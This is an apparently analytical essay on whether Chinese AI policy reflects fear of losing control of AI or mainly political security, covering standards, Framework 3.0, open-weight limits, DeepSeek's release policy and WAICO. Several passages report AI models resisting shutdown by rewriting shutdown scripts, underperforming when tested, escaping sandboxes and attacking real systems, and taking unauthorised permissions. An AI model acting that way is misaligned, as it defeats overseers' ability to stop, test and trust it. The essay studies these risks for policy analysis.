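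A remark by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, fits her account. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. If other executives and officials think as he does, concern in China will grow as its AI becomes more capable.

The evidence on reputation is more mixed. In September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in English and Chinese, and a column in Mint's *AI race* describes the English text as clearly meant for Western audiences. But version 2.0 also had an official translation, and Sheehan and Singer still thought its main audience was domestic. Reputation also cannot explain why Xi listed loss of control in his January 2026 speech to the Politburo, because that speech was closed. The progress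 of Chinese models can explain it, which makes that the stronger half of Lu's account.

### Would the Party build a machine it could not command?

The Party's concern for its own power can also lead to the reassuring conclusion that it will surely refuse to build an AI system it cannot command, since it tolerates no rival parties and no army outside its command. Elon Musk says he put a version of this argument to Chinese officials in 2023.

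The argument is persuasive because it relies only on the leaders' self-interest, and does not require them to care about humanity or follow alignment research. Sinocism records that the issue of *Qiushi* containing Wen Ping's essay also had a study guide on why the Party centre's unified leadership is the "highest principle" of the Party's leadership. A superintelligence with its own aims would violate that principle more thoroughly than any dissident could. Chinese leaders can also act fast against a company once they decide to, as they showed in their crackdown on the technology sector.

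But the leaders' wish to stay in charge would lead them to stop a dangerous system only if they recognised it in time and believed that stopping it would hurt them less than going ahead.

Rulers may overrate their grasp of the technology. In 2023 the researchers Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley wrote in *Foreign Affairs* of China's "blithe attitude toward technological risk" and Beijing's "crisis mismanagement". The Taipei Times, which quotes them, gives the example of stifled inquiries into the COVID-19 outbreak. Officials who expect punishment for bad news tend to pass on less of it, and Party staff already select and rehearse the experts who lecture the Politburo. Xi might therefore learn of a laboratory's doubts about a prized model late or not at all.

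Doctrine could make this worse. Wen Ping insists that AI, however complex its architecture, remains "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect". An official who believes machines are tools by nature may blame users when something goes wrong and be slow to suspect that the system itself is resisting correction.

Chinese leaders may also fear a rival's lead in AI more than they fear AI itself, since the Party could also lose power through military defeat or dependence on foreigners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader thinks rushing AI development carries a 2% chance of producing a system nobody can stop, while delaying it carries a 20% chance of leaving China at America's mercy. If he considers the two outcomes equally bad, he will rush, even if he hates the idea of sharing power with a machine.

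Some statements by Chinese officials suggest that they reason this way. Chen predicted that countries whose algorithms find targets faster will have the advantage in war, and warned that those ahead in AI may "monopolize" industry standards. Calls for caution from abroad can strengthen the fear. When Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, urged a slower pace in September 2026, he also asked Washington for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a Cold War manual for containing China. Eric Xu used the risks as an argument for speed, suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

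Finally, leaders may assume a system is safe because its output is censored. For a long time the CAC's tests dealt mainly with political content, and Arcesati and Creemers describe technical standards meant to keep chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Such tests check what a model writes in answer to a question. But an agent also opens files and runs commands over many steps, so it can do great damage without writing anything forbidden.

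Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity test, according to the American firm Frontier Security, cited by The Korea Times. Testing the model's answers about Tiananmen Square would not have revealed that risk. Some Chinese developers clearly understand the difference between political compliance and safe behaviour. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". It is much harder to establish whether the country's leaders understand the difference too.

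### Precautions that serve both fears

The obvious objection to this reading is that a leader can fear both a faked video of himself and an AI that nobody can stop. Chinese officials published warnings about both in September 2026. Framework 3.0, published the same month as Chen's article, warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. That warning is hard to read as a worry about censorship. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described.

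Many precautions also serve both purposes. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and for ways to trace what they have done. The police could use such a record to find whoever used an agent to spread rumours, and engineers could use it to find out why an agent deleted a hospital's files. The Party's wish for obedient AI also gives it a selfish reason to fund alignment research, because a model that does not reliably do what its makers intend can't be relied on to obey the Party.

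Political security is probably still the stronger motive. Xi has called it the root of national security since 2014, and Chen can describe the threats to it in detail, whereas Xi has never publicly described how an AI system might escape human control. But the January speech to the Politburo and Framework 3.0 are both evidence against the claim that safety in Beijing means *only* the Party's security.

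To find out how much weight the technical fear carries, outsiders need cases in which the two fears call for different actions.

| Case | If political security is the only motive | If leaders also fear loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a powerful model only in-house | Officials take little interest, because the public never sees its output | Officials require tests of its behaviour before staff rely on it |
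| A model passes every content test but resists shutdown in trials | Release goes ahead | Officials delay it |
| The state funds research on AI safety | Money goes to filters and the detection of fakes | Money also goes to studying deception and alignment |
| A Chinese agent escapes from a test | Officials hush it up to protect China's image | Officials investigate, and may share the technical details abroad |

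Arcesati proposes a similar test: whether Xi's speech leads to faster technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Her test is useful, but its result may be unclear, since Beijing could do both, and tighter regulation could itself include tests for dangerous behaviour. Secrecy after an accident would also be ambiguous, because a frightened government might hide its failures too. The in-house model offers the clearest comparison, because a model used only by a company's engineers can hardly stir up the public but could still copy itself to outside computers or sabotage the work its makers give it.

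## What Chinese rules require of AI developers

A Chinese company that uses a powerful model only in-house does not have to put it through the country's main tests. The binding regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, and the national standard that supports it cover services offered to the public in China. This scope fits the view that political security is the main motive, since officials step in where citizens can read a model's output. But that motive makes it hard to explain some of the documents that Chinese agencies issued in 2026, including one that gives a more detailed description of machines that resist shutdown than Xi ever has.

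### From training data to public release

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public would work from a standard called GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

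Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, a company must check a random sample, and it may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collecting, then filter all the data. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images and so on) by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. Automated tools check a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. During training, engineers must treat safe output as one of the main measures of the model's quality and look regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

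Before launch, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC, the internet regulator. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions that might prompt a risky answer, 500 that the model must refuse, and 500 that it must not refuse. The last set has to cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

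Registration is less predictable than it looks from these numbers. The system remains opaque to developers, and researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have pointed out weaknesses in it, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025).

After release, the company still has to monitor what users type, suspend those who keep entering forbidden material, and employ people to check output quality. It must update its list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week and its test questions every month, and repeat its own safety assessment after every important change to the model. Separate binding rules require labels on AI-generated content.

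The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, and the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it that way. But a compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions explains that a recommended standard becomes an obligation in practice once the CAC refers to it when enforcing its rules. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often update their models.

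### Thirty-one risks, and none about dangerous capabilities

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected works | 5 | 20 | 100 |
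| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All groups | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company can distribute the other 870 of its 2,000 questions as it likes.

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the state, harming national security or the national image, and promoting separatism or instability. Two more, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are vague enough for officials to use politically. Many governments police the remaining three "core values" risks: terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography.

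None of the standard's 31 items covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, deceiving testers, or resisting shutdown. The terrorism item is about promoting terrorism, and a model could explain how to grow a pathogen without promoting anything. A strict examiner might still fail that answer for endangering someone's health.

To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks to at least 90% of the sampled questions. If an assessor used all 2,000 questions, the model could give 200 bad answers. With the minimum of 50 questions per risk, it could fail every question on subversion, national security, separatism and terrorism and still score 90%. The refusal test makes this less likely. Tech Jack Solutions reports that assessors draw 1,000 of the content questions, which would allow 100 failures, and 300 of the questions that the model must refuse. The model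 has to refuse 95% of those, so it can make only 15 mistakes.

A 90% pass mark is reasonable for common faults such as clumsy stereotypes, but far too low for rare, severe ones. A model that gave working instructions to 1% of the people who asked how to poison someone would pass easily.

The standard therefore gives little support to the view that Beijing's rules reflect a fear of losing control of AI. It also supports the rival view less than it first appears to. Twenty-three of the 31 risks are about discrimination, business conduct, individual rights and reliability, and CSET's translators mostly translated *anquan* as "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Much of the standard is ordinary consumer protection, though it gives censorship more questions per risk than privacy or copyright.

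### Measures aimed at severe harm

Chinese officials have written about severe harm mostly in documents with less legal force. The most detailed is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the committee that also administers the generative AI standard. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

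Framework 3.0 says that a model pursuing a goal might escape human control by taking permissions and outside resources that nobody gave it, getting around safeguards, hiding its real abilities and deceiving its testers. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores. It concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and their safety tests harder to trust. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* adds that China's framework recognises that advanced AI might replicate itself and seek power.

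The framework explains a danger, so at least the specialists and officials who wrote it have reached the second degree of understanding. The preface describes the framework as part of the search for answers to four "questions of the times", presumably those Xi asked in Shanghai two months earlier. If so, the drafters saw themselves as following his lead.

The framework also helps to interpret Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because it uses the same two Chinese words as headings. Its inherent risks include models that deceive their testers, but also biased training data and foreign export restrictions that cut off China's chips. It lists AI escaping human control as a secondary risk, along with damage to society and the environment. Xi could have been thinking of alignment when he mentioned inherent risks, but an official who knew this classification could just as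 well have thought of American sanctions. The phrase is therefore weaker evidence of a concern with alignment than it seemed.

An appendix proposes practical limits on AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* compares these limits to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk operations, and operators cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. These precautions are sensible even against a deceptive agent, because an agent with few permissions can do less damage. But human approval helps only if the person understands what the agent is really asking to do.

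The framework is guidance rather than law. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick regulators can use to measure companies. The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to allow room for errors in new products.

Rules for agents may become stricter. The May 2026 policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" as a risk, and developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard. On 1 September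 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Her request is notable because the CAC spent years mainly testing for political content.

Several other measures require less than their titles suggest. The Cybersecurity Law amendments, in force since January 2026, commit the state to monitoring AI's risks, supervising its safety, supporting research and building computing infrastructure, but they set no test that a model must pass. The CAC's July 2026 initiative on AI agents deals with global governance. According to DigiChina, one section is about "respecting diverse governance models", which is aimed more at other governments than at Chinese engineers.

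| Measure | Status | What it does about severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Very little; covers public services |
| Generative AI standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used in registration | No category for dangerous capabilities |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, 2026 | Binding, mainly as general duties of the state | Calls for monitoring and supervision |
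| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Official policy; a mandatory standard is in draft | Asks developers to detect and stop improper actions |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Recommended | Explains loss of control and proposes safeguards |
| Initiative on agents, July 2026 | Voluntary | Seeks international agreement |
| Companies' AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Promise tests for severe threats |
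| China AI Safety and Development Association | No power over companies | Has proposed early-warning thresholds |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework | Voluntary | Sets red lines that developers can adopt |

Generally, the more directly a document deals with severe harm, the less it requires anyone to do. The agent standard would be the exception if officials finish it and include tests that a dangerous model would fail.

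Kendra Schaefer expects testing before release to increase, and it may follow the same pattern. By July 2026 Chinese authorities had started to build a national safety benchmark. Richard Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as examples of the concerns it addresses. Testing for these problems could help a company improve a customer-service bot, but it might not show whether the company's best model can hack into a power station.

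### Limits on open-weight release

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that developers cannot update every copy and that users can remove a model's safeguards. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 analysts expected the government to act soon, as Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

By then, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the aims were to protect national security and keep hold of cutting-edge technology, and that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. It adds that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had made China more concerned about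 its own models. These motives, and the commerce ministry's role, suggest that officials were thinking more about rivals copying Chinese technology than about AI escaping human control.

Two of the anonymous sources said that the scope was still under discussion and that any limits might apply only to future models. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, analysed the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. He argues that the government already has the power to restrict open releases, and that its failure to do so suggests officials do not consider the security risks serious enough.

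Webster's inference is reasonable, though officials may be worried and still think the commercial and diplomatic benefits of open models are worth the danger. They could also privately press a company to hold back a model. Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, but Webster concludes that this choice was probably commercial rather than a result of official pressure, since DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai went on publishing theirs.

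The reporting on these talks describes no case of a Chinese authority delaying a model because of a dangerous capability. This is only weak evidence that officials are unconcerned, as the comparison of costly signals showed, and they might also have kept such an order secret.

Xi called for encouraging open source on 17 July, but it remains unclear whether China will restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about security, and that the generative AI regulation gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. A later proposal for new export controls renewed speculation about a crackdown, but Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets it as Beijing showing that it can stop the outflow of open AI, without doing so now.

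If officials do impose limits, the design of those limits will reveal more about their motive than the announcement will. Restricting access to whichever models rank highest overall would mostly protect Chinese know-how. If the limits instead depended on tests for cyberattack, biological-weapons or self-replication capabilities, that would suggest officials fear what the models might do, particularly if the limits also applied to models that Chinese users download.

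### What developers publish and what testers find

Chinese companies have promised more testing than they have shown. According to Longterm Wiki, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, promising to look for severe threats by attacking their own models and to be open about what frontier models can do. The text resembles the Seoul Commitments, which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), encourage companies to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crosses them.

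In September 2025 an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*). DeepSeek published no results. The documentation for its V3.2 model, released that December, did not mention any safety tests before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out, though the company may have run them anyway. Experts quoted by Digitimes think Chinese companies keep such findings quiet because Beijing is alert to AI's dangers and bad news could hurt confidence in the market. If they are right, official concern about AI risk may be making the risks harder for outsiders to see.

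Other leading Chinese developers besides DeepSeek also publish few safety results. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31 models. Many of the 857 are presumably small variants that few people would expect a company to test fully, so the share may be higher among flagship models. Actualno also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. This precaution is more useful than signing a pledge because it changes the model that users download.

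Independent testers have found the kinds of behaviour that Framework 3.0 describes. The sandbox that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed in August 2026 belonged to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. In November, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its servers, and in 12% with them. The article gives neither the number of trials nor the instructions the model received, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The difference between them is more informative, because the filters do not come with the downloaded model and anyone who runs it on their own computers gets the version that resisted more often.

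About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that addresses this problem. The company will test models it is considering for open release with the filters switched off, and approval to offer a model online will no longer count as approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will also compare each model with the best open and closed competitors in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

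DeepSeek classes a model as L1 if it is weaker than the best open model, and can publish it under its standard procedures. An L2 model matches the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can publish it only after checking it against red lines, putting safeguards in place and getting an ethics committee's approval. An L3 model matches the leading closed models in at least one area, so a model with mediocre overall scores could be L3 if it were unusually good at hacking. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek keeps an L3 model's weights private unless it can document enough of a safety margin.

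The scheme's weakness is that L1 depends on what competitors have already released. If another company published a model that could help design a pathogen, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one with no red-line analysis. A second such model would add less danger than the first, which is an argument for allowing it, but if every developer applied the same rule, the most careless one would set the safety standard for all of them.

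The policy is still the clearest sign so far that a leading Chinese developer might give something up for safety. It came after Framework 3.0 and the commerce ministry's meetings, so official pressure may have contributed. Foreign customers may also have influenced it, since the policy's title uses "systemic risk", the European Union's AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. But DeepSeek has not yet given anything up, because it has not withheld a particular model under the new rules, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out. It will list the risks it assessed when it releases a model, but it has not committed to publishing the full analysis of its safety margins, and its own committee decides whether to approve the riskier releases.

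## What China wants from AI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build AGI. The Chinese government's published aims are instead economic growth, a supply of chips that the United States cannot cut off, faster scientific progress, and more influence over international rules. Analysts disagree about whether the government mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy or also wants the world's most capable systems and the power they might bring.

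### Targets and dates

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Under its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, officials are to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. In March 2026 the legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

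| Document | Deadline | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 2020 | Keep pace with the world's leaders; a core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan |
| 2017 plan | 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; over 400 billion yuan |
| 2017 plan | 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation; over 1 trillion yuan |
| AI Plus | 2027 | Over 70% adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications |
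| AI Plus | 2030 | Over 90% adoption |
| AI Plus | 2035 | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |
| Five-year plan | Every year to 2030 | Research spending grows by over 7% |
| Five-year plan | 2030 | Core digital industries reach 12.5% of GDP, up from 10.5% in 2024 |

The 2017 plan set goals for China's standing relative to other countries, while the AI Plus targets are for how many people and businesses use AI. The policy doesn't specify how officials should measure adoption, so a phone with an AI assistant that its owner never opens might count.

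China may already have met its older target, which was set for 2030. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi put China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). That meets the target four years early if officials count those industries as they counted the core AI industry in 2017, but the name is different and the two categories may not cover the same industries.

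None of the five-year plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI itself. The plan also labels its research and digital-industry figures "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects to reach them, whereas those for grain capacity and carbon emissions are binding on officials. AI is more prominent in the plan's text, which mentions it 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's forum on the plan.

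### Growth, chips and science

The case for AI as a source of growth rests on advantages China already has. According to Xinhua, Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country had abundant data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with universities and research institutes working alongside them. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls this the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of company-led AI innovation, after decades of reliance on state universities and institutes.

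Several of the uses of AI in China's five-year plan address problems the plan acknowledges, including weak consumer demand and a changing population. It proposes AI phones and household robots to encourage spending, and robots for industries that are short of workers. AI would help local clinics with diagnosis and farms with breeding and disease prevention. The plan also predicts that AI will create jobs. A government could do all of this with cheap, reliable models that are somewhat behind the best in the world.

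Xi conceded in April 2025 that China still has "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies, according to CSIS's fuller translation of the readout, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. He asked officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an AI system that is *zizhu kekong*, free of dependence on foreigners. Within about a week, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to show that they were following his instructions, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*.

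The five-year plan turns that instruction into a long list. It calls for improving older and more advanced chipmaking methods, and for developing processors, dense memory, manufacturing equipment and materials. A long list makes sense, because a fast processor is of little use without memory to feed it data, machines to manufacture it and software that lets programmers use it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in DigiChina's forum that the previous plan predates the sweeping US chip controls of 2022 to 2025. He finds the new plan more driven by security, and focused less on any single chip target than on strengthening everything around the chips.

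Science comes first among the six AI Plus areas. Xi wants AI to change how researchers work in every field, and the five-year plan promises scientific models and datasets for subjects such as new materials, energy and the life sciences. Beijing has more reason to want very capable systems for science than for clinics or farms. A year-old model can still sort customer complaints well enough, but even a slightly better model for designing experiments could lead to discoveries that would be missed with a weaker one.

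### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also told the Politburo that countries should agree on global AI rules and technical standards soon, and that China should help poorer countries build up their abilities. Standards matter commercially because companies whose products already meet them have a head start. China is pursuing these goals mainly through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

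Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Maxim Oreshkin, co-chair of Putin's AI commission, signed for Russia, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Iran and Serbia. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and the EU members are absent. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the conference the next day.

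A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, WAICO has three priorities: training people and sharing technology; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, which includes building open-source projects together; and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. None of these priorities would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or stop a dangerous model, although its founding agreement mentions safe development.

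WAICO's relationship to the United Nations is vague. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. When a journalist asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's own AI governance platform, Chinese spokesman Lin Jian answered that China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework, but he did not say which body would do what (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

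WAICO is also still mostly a plan. China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026), when the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru, 2026). SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and considers it an open question whether they will shape the rules together or adopt Chinese standards. The second seems more likely to me because China brings the engineers, the training places and the headquarters.

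Open-weight models are the other half of China's offer to developing countries. A university in Kenya can download a Chinese model for free, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own computers, and no foreign government can switch it off. Chinese companies publish these models for anyone to use, so the state mostly contributes training and support, through the 5,000 training places and regional centres that Xi promised in Shanghai and the five-year plan's support for open-source communities worldwide. China gains users who know its tools and may later buy its cloud services or chips. These models give China less leverage than chips give America, because Beijing cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

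### Spreading AI or racing for AGI

Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited DigiChina's forum, argues that Beijing does not organise its policy around AGI. In her account, officials have told companies to concentrate on upgrading existing industries, selling AI to businesses, using scarce computing power efficiently and obeying the rules. She says they consider AGI worth researching but are not staking the country's future on it. Her best evidence is that they rarely mention it. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omits AGI, and the five-year plan contains only one phrase about it.

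William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued for years that China is pursuing AGI, partly by methods that American laboratories neglect. In a 2025 study of Wuhan, written with Daniel Chou, they described the city's rollout of AI in robots, factories and public services as an alternative path to AGI, because systems that act in the physical world can learn from it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" American programme to reach AGI first.

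The disagreement affects US policy. If Beijing is racing for AGI, an American pause might let it take the lead. But if Beijing mostly wants better factories and hospitals, the fear of losing that race is a weaker reason to accept dangerous shortcuts.

Translation makes it harder to tell what China wants from AI. In CSET's English version of Xinhua's April 2025 readout, Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI, while in CSIS's version he wants it to "gain an advantage". Both phrases translate the same Chinese words, but the first sounds like a bid for dominance and the second like ordinary industrial policy.

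### Where the money and computing power go

If a government with 100,000 advanced chips were racing for AGI, it would probably give most of them to one or two laboratories for a few very large training runs. If it instead wanted AI used throughout industry, it would spread them among cloud companies that run trained models for thousands of customers.

China's policy seems aimed at spreading computing power widely rather than concentrating it. Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's forum that the state wants to pool computing power nationally and send work to data centres with spare capacity. It also wants to stop local officials building data centres that nobody needs, and to move companies onto shared cloud services. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. The five-year plan also promises cheaper computing for small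 and medium-sized businesses, which would be an odd priority for a government saving its chips for one large project.

One line in the plan points the other way, calling for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which could train a single very large model. But the clusters could also serve millions of ordinary users, and a feasibility study commits the government to very little.

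The Chinese state is spending heavily on technological independence. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, and a national AI fund launched in January 2025 has about 60 billion. Charles Sun of Yale describes other incentives in the DigiChina forum. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips.

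This spending shows that Beijing is willing to pay for independence, and it has announced no comparable fund for AGI. But the spending doesn't settle whether Beijing wants AGI, because a country that wanted AGI but lacked chips would also start by paying for chips.

### AGI in the plans and in the laboratories

The five-year plan's phrase about AGI appears in a list of technologies to encourage, after AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence. EUCLERA translates it as "exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual name for AGI, and Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) used "artificial general intelligence" for the same phrase in the draft plan. Costigan's argument that the term means general-purpose AI and does not imply a humanlike mind is therefore weak. Her point about priority is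 stronger, since the phrase comes with no deadline or budget, while AI Plus has numerical targets for adoption.

The Politburo used the same term in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when it called for attention to the development of AGI. This is among the best evidence for Hannas and Chang's side, because it came from the top of the Party. But officials may have been using the term then to mean ChatGPT and its competitors, which were general-purpose in a way that earlier AI was not.

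A less noticed line in the five-year plan supports Hannas and Chang's argument better. The plan's scientific projects include a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is a firmer commitment than exploring pathways. An analyst who searched only the AI chapters would miss it, because it appears under brain science, next to the treatment of brain diseases. The separate entry on AI covers chips, software and algorithms and does not mention general intelligence. But the plan lists dozens of projects, from deep-sea drilling to asteroid defence, and one line among them does not show a national race to build general intelligence.

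Chinese laboratories are far more open about wanting AGI. Like Liang, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been public about this, saying in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The laboratories' ambition matters more because the state increasingly lets them choose what to build. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, observes in DigiChina's forum that on state-funded projects, the five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom over technical routes, partners and spending. The government could therefore help pay for AGI research without adopting AGI as its goal.

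For the same reason, the lack of an official AGI programme is weaker evidence than Costigan's account suggests. In the United States, too, companies rather than the government have led the pursuit of AGI. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to competition between states and try to speed up its development and use. The main difference he sees is that Beijing intervenes more in the market. If he is right, Chinese companies could race for AGI while their government talks mostly about using AI in factories.

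Beijing wants China to become a global leader in AI and other frontier technologies, and in its five-year plan it promises "extraordinary measures" to get there, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mainly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. Leadership could mean having the best robots, the most users or the cheapest models, and the plan's stated aim is specifically to seize strategic advantages in AI's industrial applications.

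### Open models and scarce chips

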